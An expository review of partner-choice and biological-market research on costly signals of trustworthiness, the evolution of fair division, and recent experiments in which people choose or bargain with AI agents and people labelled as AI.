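A signal can also be honest because cooperators give up less to send it. If the gift takes 1 point from a cooperator and 4 from a defector, the defector still loses by faking, while the cooperator gains 9. The signal stays honest because of what a defector would have to give up, so honest candidates need not waste much. A contest of generosity can therefore inform choosers as well as benefit the recipients, provided that defectors would lose by keeping up.

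How a person decides to help can also signal trustworthiness. Someone who first works out how burdensome a favour will be may refuse if the burden is heavy, whereas someone who agrees at once gives up that chance. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, found in two experiments that people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers judged people who cooperated this way to be more trustworthy, and these people did in fact behave more trustworthily.

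### Punishment as a signal of trustworthiness

People sometimes give something up to punish a person who has treated a stranger selfishly. In the Live Science article *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*, Jillian Jordan gives the example of Dan, who criticises a colleague for using Facebook at work. Another colleague, Charlotte, may then trust Dan not to slack off on a project with her.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, modelled punishing people who mistreat others as a signal to choosers. In their model, some candidates are trustworthy, meaning that they do best by cooperating when someone trusts them, and others are exploitative. Punishing is a greater burden for some candidates than for others, so the chance of being chosen makes it worthwhile only for some. Jordan and colleagues argue that it will more often be worthwhile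 for trustworthy people, because whatever rewards them for behaving well, such as grateful victims or an approving boss, tends to reward them for preventing harm to others too. They also have more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

Helping a stranger should be a better signal than punishing, because helping and being trustworthy both involve giving something up for another person. The following example uses values covered in Jordan and colleagues' simulations. Half the candidates are trustworthy. A chooser gains 1 point by accepting a trustworthy candidate and loses 2 by accepting an exploitative one. Punishing is a small sacrifice for 40% of trustworthy candidates and 10% of exploitative ones, and helping is a small sacrifice for 90% and 10%. Candidates send a signal whenever it requires only a small sacrifice, and the sacrifices required for the two signals are independent.

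| What the chooser knows | Chance that the candidate is trustworthy | Chooser's average payoff from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −0.5 |
| Punished, and had no chance to help | 80% | 0.4 |
| Punished, but chose not to help | 31% | −1.1 |
| Helped, but chose not to punish | 86% | 0.6 |

A chooser should accept a punisher who could not have helped, but reject one who could have helped but didn't. Candidates who can help then have no reason to punish instead to improve their reputation.

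Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with about 1,200 pairs of people. One member of each pair could punish a selfish stranger, share money with a stranger, or do both. The other then decided how much to send the first in a Trust Game. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who sent the signal and those who didn't.

| Signal | Share who used it | Extra money that choosers sent them | Extra money that they returned |
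|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing, when helping was impossible | 41% | 16 | 8 |
| Punishing, when helping was possible | 30% | 4 | About 0 |
| Helping, when punishing was impossible | 81% | 39 | 25 |
| Helping, when punishing was possible | 82% | 37 | 22 |

When punishment was the only signal available, punishers were more trustworthy and choosers trusted them more. Both effects shrank when people could also help, but the option to punish made little difference to the value of helping as a signal. A second experiment replicated the 16-point difference with 405 choosers. It also tested whether choosers expected punishers to retaliate against them. Another 421 choosers played an Ultimatum Game, in which the recipient can reject a low offer and leave both players with nothing. If choosers expected punishers to retaliate, they should have made them larger offers, but they offered punishers only 3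 points more.

The evidence that punishment signals trustworthiness is fairly strong, because the experiments measured how punishers behaved as well as what others thought of them. The evidence for why it does so is weaker. Jordan and colleagues did not vary how much trustworthy and exploitative people lost by punishing, so the experiments don't show that a difference in these losses makes the signal reliable. People who dislike unfairness might both punish it and return more money. That would not explain why fewer people punished when they could also help, although some who had already shared money may have felt they had done enough.

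The model also explains earlier results that seemed to conflict. Choosers trusted punishers much more in an experiment that gave them no information about helping, but punishment had little effect on trust when they could see who had helped. Later work gives the theory mixed support. In the online experiment by Batistoni and colleagues, heavier punishers were somewhat more popular with bystanders, but candidates did not compete by punishing.

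### Moral judgements as a signal

Choosers also draw conclusions from what candidates say is right. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they would typically approve of pushing him. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they have good results, so they would refuse. Roughly seven in ten people in these experiments refused.

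Everett and colleagues suspected that partner choice helps explain why most people's intuitions lean this way. Someone who rules out certain acts should be easier to rely on than someone who will weigh the benefits of betraying a friend. Refusing may also show an aversion to hurting people. To test whether choosers reason this way, the researchers showed participants other people's judgements, then had them play a Trust Game with those people.

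| Experiment | Participants | Money sent to someone who rejected the sacrifice | Money sent to someone who approved it | Would rather play with the one who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 65% |

In the trapdoor version, a switch drops the stranger onto the tracks, so nobody has to push him. The preference remained, which suggests that it is not only a dislike of people who approve of physical assault. In another experiment, 292 participants rated someone who approved the sacrifice as more moral if that person had found the decision difficult, but they did not send that person significantly more money.

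A simpler explanation, that people trust those who agree with them, can account for at most part of these results. Everett and colleagues point out that participants who approved the sacrifice themselves showed no consistent preference for others who did. In the first money experiment, they even expected the person who rejected it to return more. But in these participants, a liking for people who agree with them could have cancelled out a general preference for people who refuse to kill. A partial effect of agreement would also fit the trapdoor experiment, where only 61% of participants rejected the sacrifice, compared with 73% in the equivalent footbridge experiment, and the gap in money sent fell from 23 points to 11.

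It is also unclear why the signal should be honest, since a cheat can say as easily as anyone else that they would not push a stranger off an imaginary bridge. The judgement could still be informative if people seldom think to fake it, or if friends notice when someone's principles and conduct don't match. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people who approved such sacrifices were also less averse to harming others in everyday life. But the money that participants sent shows only whom they expected to be trustworthy, not whether they were right. In the punishment experiments, the amounts returned showed that such expectations were right.

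Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*, directly replicated the main result that people who reject the sacrifice are trusted more in games of this kind. However, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, concluded that the preference is not universal. This limits how much partner choice could have shaped moral intuitions, since refusing benefits a candidate only in a market where most choosers prefer people who refuse.

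## Whether free choice leads to fair shares

Partner choice might also explain why people want fair shares. In 2013, Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that people care about fairness because their ancestors divided the gains of cooperation with partners who could leave. Biological market theory seems to predict the opposite, that the scarcer side will take most of the gains. Both predictions follow from the same reasoning but make different assumptions about what each partner could get elsewhere.

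### From leaving a partner to wanting fairness

The argument has six steps:

1. People can produce more together than alone, and each has several possible partners.
2. They know from experience or reputation roughly how a possible partner divides what the two produce.
3. A person leaves a partner who offers less than the person's outside option.
4. People avoid a partner who demands more than others do.
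5. Shares therefore settle where each partner gets about as much as they would get elsewhere.
6. Over many generations, those who divided in this way did better than those who took too much or accepted too little, so natural selection favoured a wish for fair divisions.

Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people prefer a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, which supports the fourth step.

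The first five steps concern only behaviour. A selfish person who worked out everyone's outside options would offer the same shares, so the sixth step has to explain why people care about fairness itself. Baumard, André and Sperber argue that being fair may be the most efficient way to seem fair, because someone who cheats only when it looks safe will sometimes misjudge the risk. *Free to choose* describes how they extended this reasoning to punishment and help.

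### Two equal partners

Economists study divisions like these with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. If the two can produce 10 points together and neither will ever meet anyone else, the responder does better by accepting any offer above zero than by refusing. Selection then favours responders who accept very small offers and proposers who make them.

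In André and Baumard's 2011 model, a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 points, and the responder can refuse and look for a new partner. Chance decides who proposes at each meeting. If everyone offers 1 point, the responder's next meeting brings 9 points half the time and 1 point the other half, or 5 on average. If everyone offers 4, it brings 6 or 4, which also averages 5, and the same is true of any other usual offer. A responder who loses nothing by waiting should therefore refuse anything less than 5, so proposers have to offer an equal share.

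Waiting for another partner usually reduces what a responder can expect to get. If the next meeting would be worth 5 with no loss from waiting, the responder should accept 4.5 when refusing reduces that value by 10%, and 2.5 when refusing halves it. If the responder has no real chance of changing partners, the offer falls back to nothing.

### Strong and weak partners

André and Baumard's result does not refute Thrasymachus's claim in Plato's *Republic* that justice is only the interest of the stronger. Their model uses a coin toss to decide who proposes, which a strong person would not have to accept. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André therefore gave each individual a lasting level of strength. In the extreme version of their model, the stronger of two partners always proposes.

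A weak person can still expect 5 points from meeting another weak person, because chance decides between them. So the weak can refuse a poor offer from a strong partner and wait. Strong partners need to offer only what waiting is worth, which depends on how common weak people are and how much a refusal loses. Under the model's assumptions, the offers out of 10 work out as follows:

| Loss from refusing | Chance decides who proposes | The stronger proposes, and half the population is weak | The stronger proposes, and 5% of the population is weak |
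|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95 | 4.90 | 4.16 |
| 10% | 4.50 | 4.09 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.67 | 0.24 |

Strength matters little when changing partners is easy, but it matters a lot when changing partners is hard and the weak are few. Debove and colleagues also simulated evolution from a population in which the strong offered the weak nothing. Offers rose to nearly half when partnerships lasted much longer than the search for a new partner. This happened even when only 5% of the population was weak, and in populations as small as 50. When partnerships were brief and searches long, offers to the weak stayed very low.

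Their explanation is that a person's bargaining power depends on their best alternative, not their average one. Even a weak person who meets mostly strong people can hold out for a weak partner.

Rival models produce equal division in other ways. In Martin Nowak and colleagues' model of 2000, responders build a reputation for refusing low offers, so proposers raise their offers. Debove and colleagues object that offers stop at half only because the model's rules prevent anyone from demanding more as a responder than they offer as a proposer. In other models, so many responders refuse low offers by mistake that proposers have to offer more. None of these models gives one partner lasting power over the other.

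### When partners contribute different amounts

People do not always think equal shares are fair. They may think someone who did twice the work deserves twice the reward, a principle psychologists call equity. Debove, Baumard and André (2017) asked in *On the evolutionary origins of equity* whether partner choice could produce equity.

In their model, a high-productivity individual adds 2 units of resources for every unit of time it cooperates, and a low-productivity one adds 1. Two high producers make 4 units and can have 2 each, while two low producers make 2 and can have 1 each. A mixed pair makes 3 units. The high producer will leave for another high producer unless it gets 2, and the low producer will leave for another low producer unless it gets 1. These shares add up to exactly 3, so the high producer gets two thirds.

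The simulations, which ran for 8,000 generations with 500 individuals, gave the same result when changing partners was easy. Low producers gave 66% of the joint product to high-producing partners, high producers gave 33% to low-producing ones, and equal producers split it evenly. When finding a partner took a long time, whoever decided the division kept most of the product, even after producing less than half of it.

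A strong partner gets no extra share only if its strength adds nothing to what the pair produces. In many species, a strong partner brings protection, territory or access to food that two weak animals could not secure together. Debove and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why equal sharing is rare outside our species. Chimpanzees, for example, do not share equally even when they have had to work together for the food. Debove and colleagues suggest that two physically weak humans, by contrast, can often produce as much as a weak and a strong one, and that weak humans have more partners to choose from. They regard both explanations as speculative.

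### When one side is scarce

Some tasks need two people in different roles, such as a boat owner and a rower who catch fish worth 10 points together but nothing alone. With 100 owners and 101 rowers, one rower is always left without a boat and would rather work for 1 point than get nothing. Rowers therefore underbid each other until the owners take nearly all of the catch. If there are instead 101 owners and 100 rowers, the rowers take nearly all of it.

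Each person still gets about what they could get elsewhere, which is nothing for someone on the crowded side of the market. The birds that competed for the snake's nest were in this position because they could not switch to the snake's role.

The result changes if rowers can become owners by buying a boat, which takes 4 points a trip to keep. Rowers will buy boats as long as owners earn over 4 points more than they do, and owners will sell when the gap is smaller than that. The split settles at 7 points for the owner and 3 for the rower, which leaves each with 3 after the upkeep. The owner's extra share only covers the owner's larger contribution.

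Scarcity and contribution can also act together. Suppose a high and a low producer complement each other and make 5 units together instead of 3. If the high producer could get 2 units elsewhere and the low producer 1, there are 2 units left to divide between them.

| Which type is more common | High producer's share of 5 | Low producer's share of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low producers | About 4 | About 1 |
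| High producers | About 2 | About 3 |

Some members of the more common type have to pair with each other. If another member of that type, in a mixed pair, asks for much more than they earn, they can offer to take less. The rarer type therefore gets the surplus from mixed pairs. In the 2017 model, partner choice leads to proportional shares partly because the partners' contributions simply add up.

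### How often roles have to change

The fairness account therefore depends on people moving between the stronger and weaker bargaining positions. Debove and colleagues note that biological market models attach each trader to a class, which makes sense for males and females or for two species, while their own models let individuals switch classes freely. A person might be a rower when young and an owner later, or lack meat one week and have plenty the next.

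But role changes lead to fair shares only if they happen quickly compared with how much people lose by waiting. In André and Baumard's model, the responder has an even chance of proposing at the next meeting. If roles instead change only once in a hundred meetings on average, and a refusal still loses 10%, the responder should accept about 0.8 points instead of 4.5. Almost every division would then be very unequal, even though everyone might average 5 points a meeting over a lifetime. Roles change quickly enough when someone helps a neighbour dig today and asks for help tomorrow, but not when a tenant might inherit land in twenty years.

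### What people do when alternatives are equal or unequal

Partner choice seemed unlikely to produce fairness because people who compete to be chosen tend to give or keep too much. In *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, Debove and colleagues attributed this to unequal outside options. Their behavioural experiment, agent-based simulations and game-theoretic model all supported the conclusion that partner choice leads to fair divisions only when the partners have equal outside options.

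The experiment supports the claim that people's outside options affect the shares they receive. It is much weaker evidence that this process created the human sense of fairness, because the adults tested already had ideas about fairness. The result also counts against the simple claim that free choice leads to fair shares, since free choice produced unfair divisions when outside options were unequal.

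Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, added one competitor to a two-person Ultimatum Game and found that even this slight competition greatly changed the offers people accepted. They could not explain the changes by assuming that everyone is selfish and fully rational. Among such players, a lone responder would already accept almost nothing, so a rival responder could hardly lower the offer further. They concluded that an explanation must include both concern for fairness and mistakes.

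Choice can also widen gaps between pairs while keeping the division within each pair fair. For example, if high producers work only with each other, they might earn 2 units each while low producers earn 1, whereas mixed pairs that split equally would give everyone 1.5. *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* reports an experiment on this problem with 336 people in groups of eight, whose members differed in wealth and productivity. The researchers were concerned that the better off would team up and leave out people who wanted to cooperate but lacked the means to be attractive partners, and, as the title indicates, choice can increase inequality in this way.

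### Market prices that people call unfair

In one of the 28 commentaries published with the 2013 article, DeScioli (2013) objected that if outside options determine what is fair, then so do supply and demand, yet people often judge competitive prices to be unfair. In a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, for example, 82% of respondents said it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. The shop's customers had few alternatives that morning, so the theory of outside options predicts the higher price.

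One reply is that if our ancestors mostly had equal outside options, selection could have given us a fixed preference for equal or proportional shares, which we now apply to the price of shovels regardless of the current market. Another reply is that people do partly accept what competition decides. In *Delegating Responsibility to the Market*, participants could destroy part of other people's earnings after the terms of a trade had been set. They retaliated less against unfavourable terms when competition had produced them than when a trading partner had imposed them directly. But this finding concerns blame, and a worker may think the market wage unfair without blaming the employer for paying it.

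Fixed and flexible preferences for fairness lead to different predictions, so defenders of the theory need to say which they expect, or how much of each. Debove and colleagues raise the possibility that people adjust their level of fairness to cues about how well partner choice works, which might help explain inequality in some farming and herding societies and under monopolies. A two-phase economic experiment provides some evidence for flexibility. People who first met unfavourable market terms later showed less concern about unfair treatment than people who had met favourable ones. If the preference were entirely flexible, however, shoppers should have accepted the price of the shovels. Economic experiments also find that people disagree a good deal about what is fair, and the theory does not yet explain why people with similar outside options disagree.

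### People who cannot leave

The equal shares in the strength model depend on the weak being able to deal with each other. Suppose the strong prevent this, and each offers a weak partner 4 points. A weak person who refuses loses something by waiting and then only meets another strong person offering 4, so they would accept 3.9. Once everyone offers 3.9, they would accept 3.8, and so on until the offer reaches nothing. Having many strong partners available does not help the weak, because they meet them one at a time. If the weak could compare several offers at once, the strong would have to outbid each other.

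Debove and colleagues accept that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force others to cooperate with them. But they argue that guarding people is far harder than taking things from them, because a guard has to watch whom each partner deals with and loses time for productive work.

This is plausible for a small band of foragers, but a law can make guarding much easier. A landowner doesn't need to follow his serfs around if every other landowner returns runaways. Debove and colleagues mention slavery as a case where partner choice may have broken down, but call the link purely speculative. They also cite antislavery movements as evidence of people's urge to defend the weak. These movements fit a fixed preference for fairness better than a flexible one, because people condemned slavery while the enslaved still had no outside option.

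### People whom nobody would choose

In the 2017 model, the fair share for someone who produced nothing would be nothing. Most people think otherwise when that person is ill or disabled. Warneken argues in *From partner choice to equity* that putting the welfare of the needy before merit is essential to human fairness, and sees a gap here in the explanation of what is specifically human about morality.

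A defender can reply that mutual aid is also a bargain. Two farmers who each lose a harvest one year in ten would prefer a partner who shares food in bad years, since a little food matters far more to a hungry household than to a full one. This explains why people help a partner who has had bad luck, but not why they help someone whose need was permanent and obvious from the start, since a self-interested chooser would have avoided that partnership.

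Another reply is that onlookers can use a person's treatment of someone helpless to predict how that person might treat them, much as they can use the person's moral judgements. Someone who keeps 9 points instead of 5 at a helpless partner's expense gains 4. If this brings a one in five chance of losing another partnership worth 25 points, they lose 5 on average, so fair treatment is the better choice. But this works only if the onlookers object. Slave owners mostly wanted other slave owners as business partners, who had little reason to hold slavery against them.

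Duties that no onlooker enforces, such as an anonymous gift to strangers abroad, still need explaining. Baumard, André and Sperber claim that people are fair out of a real concern for fairness. This can help explain such duties, because someone with that concern will not lose it whenever a partner is powerless. But a general concern for fairness would produce the same generosity however it had evolved. A sharper test would compare people's sense of duty towards strangers who could become partners with their sense of duty towards equally needy strangers who never could. If partner choice shaped the feeling, people should usually feel a stronger duty towards the potential partners.

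## Experiments in which people choose AI partners

Biological market theory predicts that people who can choose between human and AI partners will come to favour whichever candidate treats them better. It also predicts that candidates with more generous rivals will raise their own offers, as people often do when they compete to look generous.

AI agents make the predictions easier to test, because experimenters know how each agent behaves and can sometimes set its behavior in advance. But people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, or offer it worse terms. Researchers call this the machine penalty. It could lead people to choose a less generous person over a generous AI agent.

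### Playing again or playing alone

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) ran an early experiment in which people could refuse an AI partner. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Coins, a game in which two players of different colours move around a small room and pick up coins of both colours. In the most relevant version, a player earns 3 points for picking up any coin, and the other player also gets 2 points if the coin matches the collector's own colour.

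If ten coins of each colour appear, two players who take only their own colour get 50 points each. If one of them also takes five of the other's coins, that player gets 55 and the other gets 35, so the game is a social dilemma.

McKee and colleagues built a selfish agent, whose objective included only its own points, and a prosocial one, whose objective also included the other player's. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. Three studies involved 501 people. In the first two, participants played with all four agents and stated which they preferred. In the third, 301 people each played for a minute with one agent, rated its warmth and competence, and then chose to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Participants earned money for their points, so this choice could affect their earnings.

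People more often chose to play again with agents they rated as warmer. Each one-unit rise in the warmth rating multiplied the odds of choosing an agent by 2.10, which would raise a 50% chance of being chosen to about 68%. Perceived competence made no detectable difference (p = 0.88).

Warmth and competence ratings together also predicted the choice better than the participant's own score did. By a standard measure of fit, they accounted for about 24% of the variation in choices, compared with 10% for the score. A one-minute score is a noisy measure of a partner because it also depends on where the coins fall and how well the participant plays. Participants' ratings may have reflected the agent's intentions more accurately than their scores did. This would match Martin and Cushman's finding that decisions about keeping a partner depend mostly on the partner's intentions.

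In the first two studies, the more competent an agent seemed, the less people liked it. Of the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one to the skilful one, probably because the skilful one took more of their coins.

These results only partly support the first prediction. The agents did not compete with each other or with people, since the only alternative was to play alone. Their behaviour was also fixed before the experiment began, so none could improve its offer.

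### Human and AI candidates in one market

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people and AI agents competed directly. In three studies with 975 people, they used a version of the Trust Game in which a chooser has two candidates:

1. The chooser gets 10 points and can send the candidates a question, which both answer.
2. The chooser gives all 10 points to one candidate or keeps them.
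3. The experimenters triple the gift, so the chosen candidate has 30 points.
4. The candidate returns some of the 30 points. Candidates decide how many before they know whether the chooser has picked them, and the chooser sees the amount only afterwards.

Each group had five choosers and ten candidates, and the pairings changed every round. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots run by GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Jiang and colleagues explained the rules to the bots but did not suggest a strategy.

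In the first study, participants did not know that some candidates were bots. Bots returned an average of 19.1 points and human candidates 11.4, so choosers gained an average of 9.1 points by picking a bot and 1.4 by picking a person. In principle, choosers could easily have told bots from people, because the bots' messages averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. Choosers would have earned more by always picking whoever wrote the longer message.

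Yet choosers did not favour the bots. When they gave their points to someone, they picked a person 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Their expectations suggest why:

| Candidate | Points choosers expected back | Points candidates returned |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Bot | 13.7 | 19.1 |

Choosers expected too little from bots and slightly too much from people. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to how these expectations changed over the rounds, and the results suggested that choosers were mixing up the two groups. After a bot returned a lot, they expected more from people as well as bots, and after a person returned little, they expected less from both.

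Partner choice can therefore fail to reward generosity even when every chooser would like a generous partner. A bot that returned 19 points improved the reputation of the human candidates as well as its own, and the chooser never learned what distinguished it from them. If two candidates are drawn at random from five bots and five people, at least one is a bot 78% of the time. A chooser who always picked a bot when possible would get back 17.4 points on average, compared with 15.3 for one who could not tell bots from people.

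### What happened when choosers could see who was a bot

In the second study, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates might be bots. Half the groups also saw an icon beside each candidate, showing whether it was a bot or a person. In those groups, choosers at first avoided the bots and later preferred them:

| Rounds | Picked a bot | Picked a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
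| First two | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Last five | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Both differences were only just statistically significant, with 15 groups in each condition. But the reversal is more credible because it appeared again in the third study, where groups played 18 rounds instead of 10.

In the first two rounds, choosers picked people more often than bots, even though they expected a bot to return about 13.7 points and a person 12.1. Jiang and colleagues call this a machine penalty in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper on the first two studies. By the final round, choosers expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a person.

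Two explanations fit this pattern. Choosers may have become more comfortable with bots as they dealt with them, or they may have valued a human partner as much as ever, but not enough to give up the extra points. For example, a preference for people worth 3 points would outweigh the expected difference of 1.6 points at the start but not the difference of 4.8 at the end. The two explanations could be told apart with a bot that is no more generous than a person. Choosers should eventually treat it like anyone else if their discomfort fades, but keep avoiding it if their preference remains.

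Disclosure helped choosers in the second study, who fell short of the best available payoff by an average of 2.7 points a round when they could see who was a bot and by 3.9 when they could not. It hurt bots at first but helped them once choosers had more experience. Among choosers who gave their points to someone, a visible bot received 41% of the gifts in the first two rounds and 58% in the last five, while a hidden one received about half throughout. An agent that meets each customer only once would therefore be chosen less often if it disclosed that it was a bot, unless those customers had already had good experiences with other agents.

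The icon identifying bots was useful because the bots behaved alike. They varied much less than people in how much they returned, so choosers could learn from one bot what to expect from the next. They also kept their promises, whereas people tended to return less than they had promised, and choosers learned to trust the bots' promises more when the icons were visible. If some bots were generous and others cheated, the icon would be much less useful.

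Jiang and colleagues later gave the same instructions to several other language models. All except one small model returned more points than people did, so the generosity was not unique to GPT-4o. But companies can design agents for purposes other than helping the person they deal with, and such agents may return less.

### Why the human candidates did not offer more

The second prediction had less support. In the first study, people in mixed groups returned no more than people in groups without bots (11.4 points compared with 12.3). This is not surprising, since the hidden bots barely reduced how often people were chosen. Choosers picked a given human candidate in 44% of rounds in mixed groups and 46% in all-human groups.

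Human candidates in the second study returned less in later rounds, although competition from the bots should have put more pressure on them. Choosers could see which candidates were bots and were increasingly choosing them. The human candidates were chosen less often but kept more when they were chosen, so their earnings held steady. In the longer third study, their earnings fell.

The rules of the game help to explain this. A candidate who returns 12 points and keeps 18 earns an average of 7 points a round if choosers pick them 39% of the time. A candidate who returns 19 points, as the bots did, keeps only 11 and has to be picked 64% of the time to earn as much. But choosers see the amount only after choosing, and they will probably meet other candidates next time. Candidates have no individual reputations, so a generous person mainly improves the reputation of people in general.

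The human candidates therefore faced a social dilemma among themselves. Choosers picked humans more often in groups where the humans returned more (a correlation of 0.62), so the human candidates might all have gained by being more generous. But each of them did better by returning less while the others were generous.

In the experiments where people competed by giving, by contrast, the chooser could see what each candidate had given. Jiang and colleagues' result therefore shows that a generous rival does not raise offers when candidates cannot show their own generosity before the choice. It doesn't show that people refuse to compete with machines. A direct test of that would let each candidate build up a visible record of giving under a fixed name.

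The experiment also could not show whether AI candidates would raise their offers to compete. Jiang and colleagues told the bots nothing about earlier rounds or the other candidate's message, so the bots could not learn that people were choosing other candidates or respond to a rival's message.

### People labelled as AI

Bots and people in that experiment differed in both behaviour and identity. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) separated the two by having people play every part. They put 2,234 people in groups of three, and each player's screen labelled the two opponents as Human or AI. Players did not know their own label, so they could not adjust their behaviour to it.

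Each group of three bargained over how to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds, with the same partners and labels throughout. Either two or all three players could agree on a division, and two could leave the third with nothing. A point's value fell steadily from 25.5p at the start of a round to zero after two minutes, which gave everyone a reason to settle quickly. Players could communicate only by proposing divisions.

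In groups that contained both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled Human |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 72.5p | 87.9p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the agreement | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Average earnings when part of the agreement | 87.3p | 99.6p |

Players labelled AI earned 15p a round less than the others, mostly because they got worse terms in the agreements they joined. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to these worse terms. If players labelled AI had joined as many agreements as the others, but on their own usual terms, they would have earned about 77p a round, closing only 4p of the gap. The gap remained even when all three players agreed to a division.

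Players offered worse terms to opponents labelled AI from the first proposals. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered an average of 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI, who did not know their own label, similarly offered 3.2 and 2.6.

The instructions described the AI players as acting independently for half of the groups, and as making decisions on behalf of other people for the other half. Godazgar and colleagues expected a smaller penalty for AI players representing people, because a real person would lose the money. The penalty was 16.0p for independent agents and 14.8p for delegates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the result holds outside the laboratory, people who use an AI agent to bargain for them may get a worse deal than if they bargained themselves.

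The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds, but the estimate is imprecise. The gap could have narrowed by as much as 1.2p a round, or about 11p between the first round and the last. The experiment therefore rules out that the penalty disappeared quickly, but not that it declined slowly.

Outside options can explain why a penalty might last. A player who rejects a poor offer hopes that the third player will offer more. When both opponents offer less to anyone labelled AI, rejecting one poor offer tends to lead to another, and the points lose value in the meantime. It is then sensible to accept the poor offer, and the opponents see that low offers work. Weak individuals in the models of fairness are in a similar position when they can only deal with the strong. The gap was larger for players who faced two Human opponents (14.7p) than for those who faced two AI opponents (10.0p), though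 the margins of error overlap.

### Whether the two results conflict

In the experiment with bots, people learned to prefer AI partners within ten rounds. In the bargaining experiment, ten rounds with the same partners did little to reduce the penalty. The two results would conflict if they were both about how experience with AI changes people's attitudes. But the participants did not have the same experience:

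| | Jiang and colleagues | Godazgar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who played as AI | A language model | People |
| How the AI candidates really differed from people | They returned about 7 points more out of 30 | By design, they did not |
| What a chooser lost by preferring people | About 7 points each time | Nothing detectable |
| What the chooser could decide | Whom to pick | Whom to agree with, and on what terms |

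In the first experiment, choosers who kept avoiding bots could see that bots returned much more than people, so the label was a useful cue. In the second, players who made a two-person deal kept an average of 5.4 points when their partner was labelled AI and 5.3 when the partner was labelled Human, so the label was useless as a cue and nobody had much to gain by changing their preference.

This doesn't fully explain why the penalty lasted. If players had offered AI opponents less only because they expected them to bargain differently, ten rounds should have corrected the mistake, since the opponents labelled as AI were ordinary people. Some of the penalty therefore likely reflects something else, such as a lower standard of fairness towards machines. The penalty could also have reinforced itself when low offers to AI players succeeded for the reasons given above.

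In the early rounds of the experiment with bots, choosers avoided bots even though they expected slightly more from them, which also suggests a preference that does not depend on expected returns. The simplest explanation of both results is that many people modestly prefer human partners, but a large enough difference in behaviour outweighs this preference. If so, the first prediction of market theory holds, except that an AI candidate has to be clearly and visibly better than its human rivals before choosers favour it.

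The final row of the table suggests another reason for caution. Choosers in the trust experiment had to give a candidate all 10 points or none, so they could not offer bots worse terms than people. Yet the bargaining gap consisted mostly of worse terms for bots. People who had learned to pick bots might still have given them fewer points if they could have.

Two changes to the experiments would test the account. If the bots in the trust game returned only as much as people do, choosers should still avoid them after ten or twenty rounds. If the players labelled AI in the bargaining game were bots that reliably offered better terms, the gap in inclusion should shrink or reverse, while the gap in terms might not. Godazgar and colleagues note that they observed only the deals players made, so their data cannot show what a player would have earned with a different partner.

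### When the machine penalty appears

Most research on the machine penalty assigns people a partner, so it measures how they treat an AI agent they cannot refuse. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary, and compares how people respond to artificial agents and to other people in matched two-party interactions. Its meta-analysis covers 468 results from 146 studies. On average, people were less generous, cooperative and morally engaged with agents, and saw them as less competent and likeable.

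In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was (*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*). According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), the bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that they were playing a bot. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return.

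More recent work found no penalty once people could talk to the AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing.

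| Partner and communication | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | About 77% |

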